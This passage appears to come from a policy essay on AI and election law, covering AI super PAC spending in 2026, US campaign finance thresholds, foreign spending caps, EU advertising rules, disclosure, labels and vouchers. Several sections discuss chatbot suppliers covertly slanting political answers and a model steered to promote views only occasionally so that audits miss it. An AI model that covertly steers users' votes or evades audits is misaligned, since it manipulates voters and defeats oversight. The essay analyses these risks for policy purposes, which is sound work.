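Donors could therefore keep some of their influence by paying to shape the material that chatbots draw on. But the supplier chooses which sources its model relies on, and it can make the spending worthless by changing them overnight.

Nobody has published a measurement of how well these methods work, and the people who praise them usually sell or run them. They seem most likely to work where little other information exists. Marketplace describes a candidate for the board of Denver's transit district. Chatbots didn't recognize his race, so he arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on the election site Ballotpedia to get the race listed there. This helped voters learn about all the candidates and didn't require a rich donor.

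### What AI money bought in 2026

AI suppliers and their investors also spend money on conventional election campaigning. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is about 2 percent of all outside spending on congressional races.

Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit tied to Public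 First on the condition that the money not go to elections. That condition may have had little effect, because the nonprofit could then spend more of its other funds on campaigns. By February the nonprofit had raised nearly $50 million, and its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

The $79 million does not include other suppliers' money. Meta funded committees for state races, but two of them, with a combined $65 million, were dormant in June, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Musk said in 2025 that he would cut back on political giving, but Fortune reported that he was donating again by July 2026, although his political interests go well beyond AI.

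The table shows how some of the contests turned out. The figures come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Contest | Spending by AI-focused groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, about $15 million for Alex Bores; Leading the Future, $8.1 million against | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
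| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |
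| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the New York primary. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future helped keep one critic out of Congress, but Lasher will probably vote the same way on AI. Public First did not get the candidate it wanted.

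Both networks then mostly avoided close contests. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, uses Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI groups imitated, to explain why such groups fund candidates in safe seats. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A network can advertise the combined win rate to make lawmakers fear it, and small gifts to sure winners also reward loyalty. The same practice may partly explain why AI-funded candidates won almost all their primaries in Texas and North Carolina.

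The losses in close races don't show that the money had no effect. Most of the contested general elections in the table involved Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both chambers. The industry was also unpopular. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says anger at the industry helped Democrats. Some of the industry's ads avoided the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Ads like these can earn a candidate's gratitude without voters learning what the sponsor wants.

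Steering a chatbot could be much cheaper than buying television ads. About 25 percent of eligible voters, or roughly 60 million people, have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to an estimate in The Jerusalem Post. Suppose one supplier's chatbot answers a third of them and slanted answers change 1 percent of their votes. That would be 200,000 votes, which would cost $40 million to win with television ads at $200 a vote. Spread evenly across House districts, it would be about 460 votes in each, enough to decide only the closest races. The 1 percent figure is uncertain, and a company caught doing this could lose far more than $40 million in business.

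### Whether the two arguments reach suppliers

The equality argument seems to apply to suppliers. An owner who steers a chatbot can affect far more votes than Ruth can, and he doesn't have to persuade anyone that his views deserve attention. He also can't fully defend this influence by saying that his audience chose him, because most people choose a chatbot for help with work or school.

But the same complaint applies to a newspaper owner whose readers subscribe for the sports pages. The chatbot is more worrying partly because it answers in private and can vary its answers from person to person, while rivals can see a newspaper's slant and reply to it. A few chatbot suppliers also reach much larger audiences than most newspapers ever did. Still, critics of the equality argument point out that a principle that justified controlling the chatbot owner's influence would also threaten the newspaper's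 independence.

US broadcasting law shows that a partial rule is possible. A station that gives or sells time to one candidate must generally offer rivals the same opportunity, with exceptions for news programs. The Supreme Court has accepted such rules for broadcasters because radio frequencies are scarce, but it has rejected a requirement that newspapers print candidates' replies. Chatbots don't use scarce public frequencies, so the broadcasting precedent gives little support for similar rules for them.

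The corruption argument applies to a supplier only if it trades favors. Suppose a supplier makes its chatbot praise Hale, and in return Hale blocks a bill that would regulate the supplier. He has exchanged an official act for something valuable, but no payment appears in the public record, and prosecutors would have to prove that he blocked the bill in return for the praise. If the supplier's owner has the chatbot praise Hale simply because the owner prefers him, there is no corruption of the kind US courts recognize.

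Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry is already buying policy. It reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and it says the industry's gifts to President Trump's inaugural committee brought "returns" in influence. The sums show that suppliers want influence, but they don't prove that the money bought policy, because an administration that already favored light regulation could have acted the same way without it.

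A government can also influence AI suppliers through what it buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Suppliers that want government contracts therefore have a reason to adjust their models' answers to please whoever is in office. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company may prefer to maintain one model for all its customers, so other customers could get the adjusted answers too. A cap on campaign gifts would not remove this incentive.

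### The press exemption and Moody v. NetChoice

Federal campaign law doesn't count news stories, commentary or editorials in newspapers, broadcasts and periodicals as spending, unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. In 2006 the FEC made clear that this exemption covers online publications. An editorial endorsing Hale therefore doesn't count as a contribution or expenditure, even if it helps him more than Ruth's million.

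Nobody knows whether a chatbot's answer qualifies for the press exemption. The FEC asks whether an organization is a press entity and whether it is acting as one. A supplier could argue that it is acting as one when its AI summarizes the day's news, but a chatbot that urges a user to vote for Hale in the middle of a homework question looks much less like journalism. Excluding all chatbots would be awkward, since newspapers now use them to answer readers' questions.

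A law requiring balanced answers would face a constitutional obstacle. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, partly to protect conservative speakers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes its own expressive choices when it compiles a feed under its own content standards. She added that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance."

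That reasoning would seem to protect a supplier that writes standards for its model's political answers, but it may protect an unplanned slant less well. The majority did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it hands moderation decisions to an AI tool. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If other judges agree, an owner who deliberately slants a chatbot would, oddly, have a stronger claim to protection than one whose chatbot slants by accident.

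### Competition, users and audits

Competition limits suppliers' power over campaigns. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best models, and Hale's staff can compare several before choosing one, so a supplier that refuses to argue his case loses his campaign as a customer.

Competition works less well for voters, who have to notice a slant before they can leave because of it. In the eight-week experiment, covert steering made people only slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot. Competition also can't correct a bias that all suppliers share. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive funded opposite sides in the fight over AI regulation, but both companies need data centers. If every chatbot were slightly biased toward data centers, switching wouldn't help.

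Outside audits can find what individual users miss. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, tested six default consumer models with 2,400 election questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers to 89 percent of ordinary questions in English, Google's Gemini 3.5 to 84 percent, Grok 4.3 to 66 percent, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to 64 percent, and Meta's Muse Spark to 61 percent. Muse Spark also gave the wrong date for Election Day twice. In Spanish, 55 percent of all answers were inaccurate or incomplete. Cheaper models tended to give less complete answers, so voters who don't pay are more likely to get poor guidance on how to vote. These failures may matter for equality even if no supplier intends them.

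The audit tested chatbots on election facts and resistance to misleading questions, but not on whether they favored particular candidates. Campaigns may end up testing for that themselves. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, built a system called CampSight that shows candidates what chatbots say about them, and firms like Visigent track chatbots' answers for paying clients. A campaign that found a slant against its candidate would have a strong reason to publicize it.

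Subtle steering could still escape them all. An auditor who sends each chatbot one political question at a time would probably miss a model like the one in the covert experiment, which promotes a view only occasionally and when the conversation allows. To find it, the auditor would need thousands of long, ordinary conversations, or access to the supplier's instructions and training data.

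## Rules that count money when persuasion costs little

Most campaign law measures influence in money. It requires people to register, report or stop spending when their spending reaches a set amount, so its effect depends on how much persuasion that amount buys. A company that slants its chatbot toward one candidate might change thousands of votes without buying an ad, and no campaign finance report would show it.

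### What fits under a threshold

A group becomes a political committee, which must register and report its finances, when it receives or spends more than $1,000 in a calendar year to influence federal elections. The statute defines a committee as a "group of persons," so a person acting alone can't become one. The Supreme Court has also limited the term to groups whose major purpose is electing or defeating candidates.

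Other people and groups still have to report independent expenditures. The eCFR's *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?* requires them to file a quarterly report once they spend more than $250 on one election in a year. They must report within 48 hours if they spend $10,000, or within 24 hours if they spend $1,000 in the last 20 days before an election.

The table shows how many five-minute conversations each amount buys at the costs given earlier: 5 cents of computing for an AI conversation, $1.67 in wages for a canvasser, and $3.68 for an AI conversation with someone recruited through Meta ads.

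| Amount | AI, computing only | Canvassers | AI, including recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 5,000 | 150 | 68 |
| $1,000 | 20,000 | 600 | 270 |
| $10,000 | 200,000 | 6,000 | 2,700 |

A group could therefore hold 20,000 AI conversations before it had to register. If 5 percent of those people changed their position, as in the 2025 chatbot study, the group would gain 1,000 votes. Canvassers with the same success rate would gain 30. Inflation has cut the value of $1,000 by more than four-fifths since Congress chose the figure in the 1970s. This has made the rule much stricter for groups that pay people, but AI has made it much looser for groups that use software.

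Reaching the 20,000 conversations requires a free audience. A group that recruits through Meta ads gets about 270 conversations and perhaps 14 votes for its $1,000, so it still reaches the threshold while its effect is small. A YouTuber with 500,000 subscribers could reach 20,000 conversations if 4 percent of them accepted an invitation to talk to a chatbot.

A chatbot that praised Hale's record for ten minutes but never mentioned voting might also fall outside the reporting rule, because it might not count as openly supporting him.

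### Volunteers, software and gifts in kind

Federal law does not count a volunteer's time as a campaign contribution. For internet activity, the regulations in eCFR's *Exceptions to Contributions* also exempt the use of equipment and software, whoever owns them. An unpaid person may send messages, blog or run a website to help a candidate, even in coordination with the campaign, without making a contribution. Under FEC guidance, this activity also requires no registration or reporting.

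The FEC originally excluded the whole internet from its definition of public communications, but a court ruled that it could not. The agency responded with *Internet Communications* (2006), which covered paid ads placed on another person's website and left out everything else online. It wanted to make committees disclose their online spending without interfering with citizens who blog about politics.

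Suppose Dana, a volunteer for Hale, runs an open-weight model on her own computer. With advice from Hale's campaign, she uses it to hold 20,000 conversations with people who discuss the election online, and she pays only for electricity. A regulator could argue that a machine's conversations are not Dana's "personal services," but the exemption covers software separately, and the FEC has not ruled on a case like hers. She would fall outside the exemption if she paid more than a nominal fee for ads or bought an email list for a political committee. The US rules already take account of the cost of reaching people, which AI doesn't remove, but only when somebody pays it.

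Gifts other than money count at their usual market value. If Ruth pays for the computing behind Hale's chatbot, she can fund 140,000 conversations before reaching her $7,000 limit. A programmer who builds the chatbot for Hale in her spare time legally contributes nothing, even if a firm would have charged him $200,000. If her employer pays her to build it, the employer has made a contribution, which federal law forbids if the employer is a corporation.

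In 2016, the super PAC Correct the Record tested the limits of the internet exemption. It allegedly spent close to $6 million in open coordination with Hillary Clinton's campaign, including on a 30-person "war room" and a debate poll. It reported none of this as a contribution, on the grounds that the money went toward free online posts. In *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission* (2024), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that the exemption doesn't cover costs only "tangentially related" to a post. The FEC then dismissed the complaint a second time. According to Berg, writing for the FEC, a district judge accepted the dismissal in January 2025 and the complainants appealed. A super PAC that supplied Hale with AI-written posts would have a better claim to the exemption than Correct the Record had, because the computing that writes a post is much more closely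 related to it than a poll is.

In 2024 the FEC advised Texas Majority PAC that it could coordinate with candidates on paid door-to-door canvassing without the spending counting as a contribution, because canvassing is not a public communication. It is an open question whether the same rule would cover an AI conversation that replaces a canvasser.

### The FEC's decision on AI

The FEC has addressed AI once, in a decision about deception rather than cost. In 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned it to state that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deceptive AI content. After receiving more than 2,000 comments, the agency declined to write new rules. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the existing ban is "technology neutral" and applies to AI as it does to forged letters.

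The ban only stops candidates and their agents from posing as an opponent in a damaging way, and anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. Hale's campaign would break the law if it ran a chatbot that posed as his opponent and insulted veterans, but not if the chatbot posed as a retired nurse from the next town.

Few people could get an answer in 2026 from the FEC, which needs four commissioners to act and has two. Without a quorum, it can't hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, although the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes (Garrett, 2025, Congressional Research Service). Two House members, one from each party, asked the FEC for help with AI in July, when it lacked a quorum (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day*, 2026). More than 300 cases are waiting, nearly a third of them close to the five-year deadline for bringing them (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees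 Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). A Senate committee approved two nominees on December 1, so the quorum may soon return. By October, some candidates had hired lawyers to deal with AI attack ads (Walker, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, 2026).

### What disclosure would record

The Supreme Court majority in *NRSC* relied partly on disclosure to replace the limits it struck down. It answered the objection that earmarking violations are nearly impossible to prove by saying that weak enforcement is the executive branch's problem to fix and does not justify restricting speech.

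Relying on disclosure is reasonable for the scheme in that case, because a donor who sends money through a party leaves the same record with or without AI.

Persuasion that nobody pays for leaves no such record. When someone does pay, an independent expenditure report lists the payee, amount, date, purpose and candidate, and includes a sworn statement that the spending was independent, but it doesn't list the number of people reached. An entry for $5,000 of "digital services" could mean 1,400 conversations with recruited people or 100,000 with people who came without paid recruitment. The report would also omit the content of the conversations, which opponents can't watch as they can a television ad.

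Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how little a spending report can reveal. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate who was popular on TikTok, won the first round after declaring that he had spent nothing. Declassified intelligence documents described thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts and about $381,000 in payments to influencers by one user. The Constitutional Court annulled the election. Investigators found some of the money spent in that case, but they would have had less to find if the operator had used AI instead of influencers.

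### Spending caps in Britain, Canada and Australia

Countries that cap spending face the same problem more directly, because the cap is meant to limit how much persuading one side can do. The next table applies the US costs to single-district caps, converted at rough 2025 exchange rates.

| Who and where | Cap | Voters in a typical district | AI conversations, computing only | AI conversations, including recruitment |
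|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside campaigner for or against one UK candidate | £700 | 73,000 | 19,000 | 250 |
| UK candidate in a city seat, final weeks | about £17,200 | 73,000 | 460,000 | 6,200 |
| Outside group in one Canadian district | about C$5,200 | 80,000 | 75,000 | 1,000 |
| Party in one Australian seat | A$800,000 | 120,000 | 11 million | 140,000 |

If computing is a campaign's only expense, none of these caps restricts it much. The Canadian cap would allow a conversation with almost every voter in the district, and the Australian cap would allow about 90 with each voter. If the campaign also has to pay to recruit voters into conversations, the British and Canadian caps become tight again, in effect limiting how many voters it can pay to reach.

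Lowering the caps would not solve this. The computing for 1,000 AI conversations costs about C$70, so a cap low enough to hold a Canadian group to that number would also stop it from buying a small newspaper ad. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights held that a British limit of £5 on outside campaigners violated freedom of expression, and the UK Parliament raised it to £500 and later to £700.

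The rules on what counts as spending matter more than the level of the spending cap. Under British rules on "notional spending", a candidate who gets a service from a supplier for free or at a large discount must usually count its commercial value. That would cover free use of a commercial AI model but not a volunteer's time. Elections Canada treats an online message as election advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a placement cost, so free posts don't count.

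Australia's caps are the newest, passed by Parliament in February 2025, and should first apply at the next general election, due by 2028. A party may spend up to A$90 million nationally, a donor may give any one recipient up to A$50,000 a year, and parties must disclose gifts above A$5,000, down from nearly A$17,000. The cap for each seat counts only spending aimed at that seat, so general party ads don't use it up. Independent members of parliament objected that this favors parties, which can advertise their brand everywhere, while an independent can advertise only their own name in one seat. Cheap AI conversations could weaken that advantage if independents can persuade people to have them.

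### The European Union's advertising rules

The EU requires disclosure in political advertising and leaves spending caps to its member countries. Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It requires each political ad to carry a label naming its sponsor and a notice disclosing the amounts paid and whether the sponsor targeted particular people. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people provided the data for that purpose and explicitly consented. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's annual turnover.

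The definition of an ad is broader than the American one. It covers messages a party's own staff produce as well as those it pays others to place, so a party's AI-written campaign material could qualify. It excludes opinions people express in a personal capacity. Dana's messages would probably not count as ads if she acted alone, but they probably would if Hale's party ran the project.

Google and Meta chose to stop selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with the rules. Google announced its decision in November 2024, and Meta stopped in October 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty. The public notices therefore no longer cover political advertising on their platforms, though candidates can still post for free on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. A rich party can no longer outbid a poor one for ad space there, but an unknown candidate has also lost the cheapest way to reach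 strangers. The change also made free reach, including reach through automated accounts, more valuable.

### Counting messages or people reached

A legislature could limit the number of messages instead of their cost. This would serve the version of the equality argument that concerns a fair share of attention, and it would treat Ruth's $100,000 of messages and Owen's million accounts alike. It would also restrict speech more directly than a spending cap, because a speaker who reached the limit could not continue by finding a cheaper way to reach people.

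US courts would almost certainly reject such a cap if its purpose were equality, but they have accepted some limits that protect listeners from nuisance. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a city's ban on "loud and raucous" sound trucks, whatever their message. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), consultants who wanted to make automated political calls challenged the federal ban on making robocalls to cell phones without consent. The Court struck down an exception for calls collecting government debts but left the ban in place.

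The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that the robocall ban covers AI-generated voices, after robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Systems that text a stored list of voters usually fall outside the law, because the Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that automatic dialing equipment must use a random or sequential number generator. Congress could require consent before any first political text. That would reduce the number of texts that annoy voters, but it would most hurt candidates who can't afford television.

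The FEC already counts messages in its coordination rules, which treat mailings and phone calls as public communications once someone sends or makes more than 500 that are "substantially similar" within 30 days. A campaign that uses AI to write 20,000 different letters could argue that no two of them are similar. The regulation addresses letters customized with a recipient's name or occupation, but not letters that make a new argument to each person.

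### Checking that accounts belong to people

Identity checks that limited each person to one account would address Owen's case more precisely than a message cap, because he could still post as often as he liked. The checks would also prevent forged support, which is a reason to adopt them under both Thompson's account of corruption and the equality argument.

Rules that make political speakers identify themselves burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, reasoning that anonymity protects unpopular speakers from retaliation. In 2002 the Court also struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit before going door to door, which the village had defended as a way to prevent fraud.

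A system that confirmed an account holder was a unique person without recording a name would raise fewer objections, but a government that required it for all political speech would still be requiring a kind of permit. Platforms can adopt checks voluntarily, but they are also free to drop them. In August 2026, 18 lawmakers wrote to Meta's chief executive about the company's retreat from earlier protections, according to Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026).

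### Telling voters that a speaker is AI

Schneier and Sanders, in *Who's accountable for AI usage in digital campaign ads?*, thought the most useful new rule would be a duty to disclose interactive AI. They wrote that a text urging them to vote for someone means something to them if it comes from a neighbor but nothing if it comes from a campaign's bot. They would still talk to a bot they knew was a bot to learn about a candidate's platform. They wanted the FCC to extend its texting rules to interactive AI and Congress to extend the disclosure duty to websites and apps, because no single US agency covers all of these channels.

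Since 2019, California law has forbidden using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. A broader rule in the EU's AI Act, due to apply from August 2026, requires that people know when they are talking to a machine unless it is obvious.

Labeling AI-written messages doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by about 9.7 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no detectable difference to how much opinions changed. The tuition experiment found the same for conversations with a chatbot.

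Labels could still be useful. The harm to a sender's reputation that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found might lead some campaigns to avoid AI if they had to label it. Labels would also help voters and officials distinguish the work of a volunteer who gave up an evening from that of a program, which involves no such sacrifice, as the equal-opportunity argument requires. But labels do little for anyone who mainly objects to how much influence Ruth can buy, because they leave that amount unchanged.

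Courts have accepted disclosure more readily than limits, but laws about AI election content have fared poorly in court when they required more than a simple notice. In 2024, California passed a law that banned distributing deceptive AI content about candidates but exempted labeled satire. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, partly because the required label was so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen. He struck the law down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

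More than half the states have laws about AI in election material, and most of these laws have not faced a full ruling. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law, but only because one plaintiff, Kohls, had no standing to challenge it and the other, a state legislator, had waited too long. A short notice at the start of a conversation with a campaign's chatbot would burden speech far less than California's label did and would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge.

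### Duties on suppliers

Suppliers can see what payment records miss. A law could require them to report how many political conversations each paying customer ran, to sell to all candidates on the same terms, or to let outsiders audit their models for slant. Reporting would partly fix the disclosure problem. Equal terms would address the concern about corruption, and audits would address the concern about equality. None of these duties would cover Dana, who runs her model on her own computer.

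Judges have been wary of laws that use private companies this way. California's other 2024 law required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and Judge Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Section 230 may not cover text that a company's own model writes, but courts have not settled this. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from making newspapers' websites publish details of the political ads they carried.

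A duty to sell on equal terms resembles an ordinary business regulation, but a supplier could object that the duty would make its model write speeches the supplier disagrees with. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create sites with a message she rejected. The rule would be more likely to survive a challenge if it covered only access to the model and let the supplier apply the same content rules to every campaign. A law that required balanced answers would face an objection under *Moody*.

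The EU puts more of the burden on companies. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok under it after the Romanian vote. The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk and requires documentation and oversight for them, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those requirements.

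### Public money and vouchers

Public funding addresses both arguments for limiting political influence without restricting anyone's speech. It gives candidates without wealthy backers a way to be heard and less reason to court donors. The Supreme Court upheld public funding of presidential campaigns in *Buckley* but has since forbidden tying a candidate's grant to a rival's spending.

Cheaper persuasion could make a flat grant more effective. Suppose the saturation formula used earlier holds, and the government gives $1 million each to two campaigns, one that already has $10 million and one that has $1 million.

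| Price per exposure | Gap without grants (points) | Gap with grants (points) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| 5 cents | 28.6 | 15.7 |

At $10 an exposure, the grant barely narrows the gap between the campaigns, because neither can reach many people. At 5 cents, it nearly halves the gap, because the richer campaign is already close to saturation. If the campaigns were bidding for a fixed supply of airtime, part of the grant would go to the television stations through higher prices.

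Since 2017 Seattle has sent each eligible resident four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office who accept limits on their spending and fundraising. Two property owners sued, arguing that the tax that funds the program forced them to pay for speech they opposed. Washington's supreme court upheld the program in 2019, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Griffith and Noonen (2022), in *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding*, compared Seattle's council elections with those of other cities. They estimated that the vouchers raised the number of donors by about 350 percent and the number of candidates by 86 percent, and that incumbents did worse. These figures are imprecise because they come from a few elections in one city, but the effects are in the same direction as those of spending caps in Brazil.

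A chatbot that can persuade people to sign a petition can probably also persuade them to give a campaign $100 in vouchers, which they can't spend on anything else. The campaign could then use the vouchers to pay for the conversations. If 5 percent of the people a campaign recruited at $3.68 each gave all four vouchers, it would spend about $74 to collect $100. If it could contact its own list of supporters for free, it would spend $1. Candidates who already had an audience would collect the most, and Seattle would have to decide whether a voucher still shows what a person wants when a machine persuaded them to give it.
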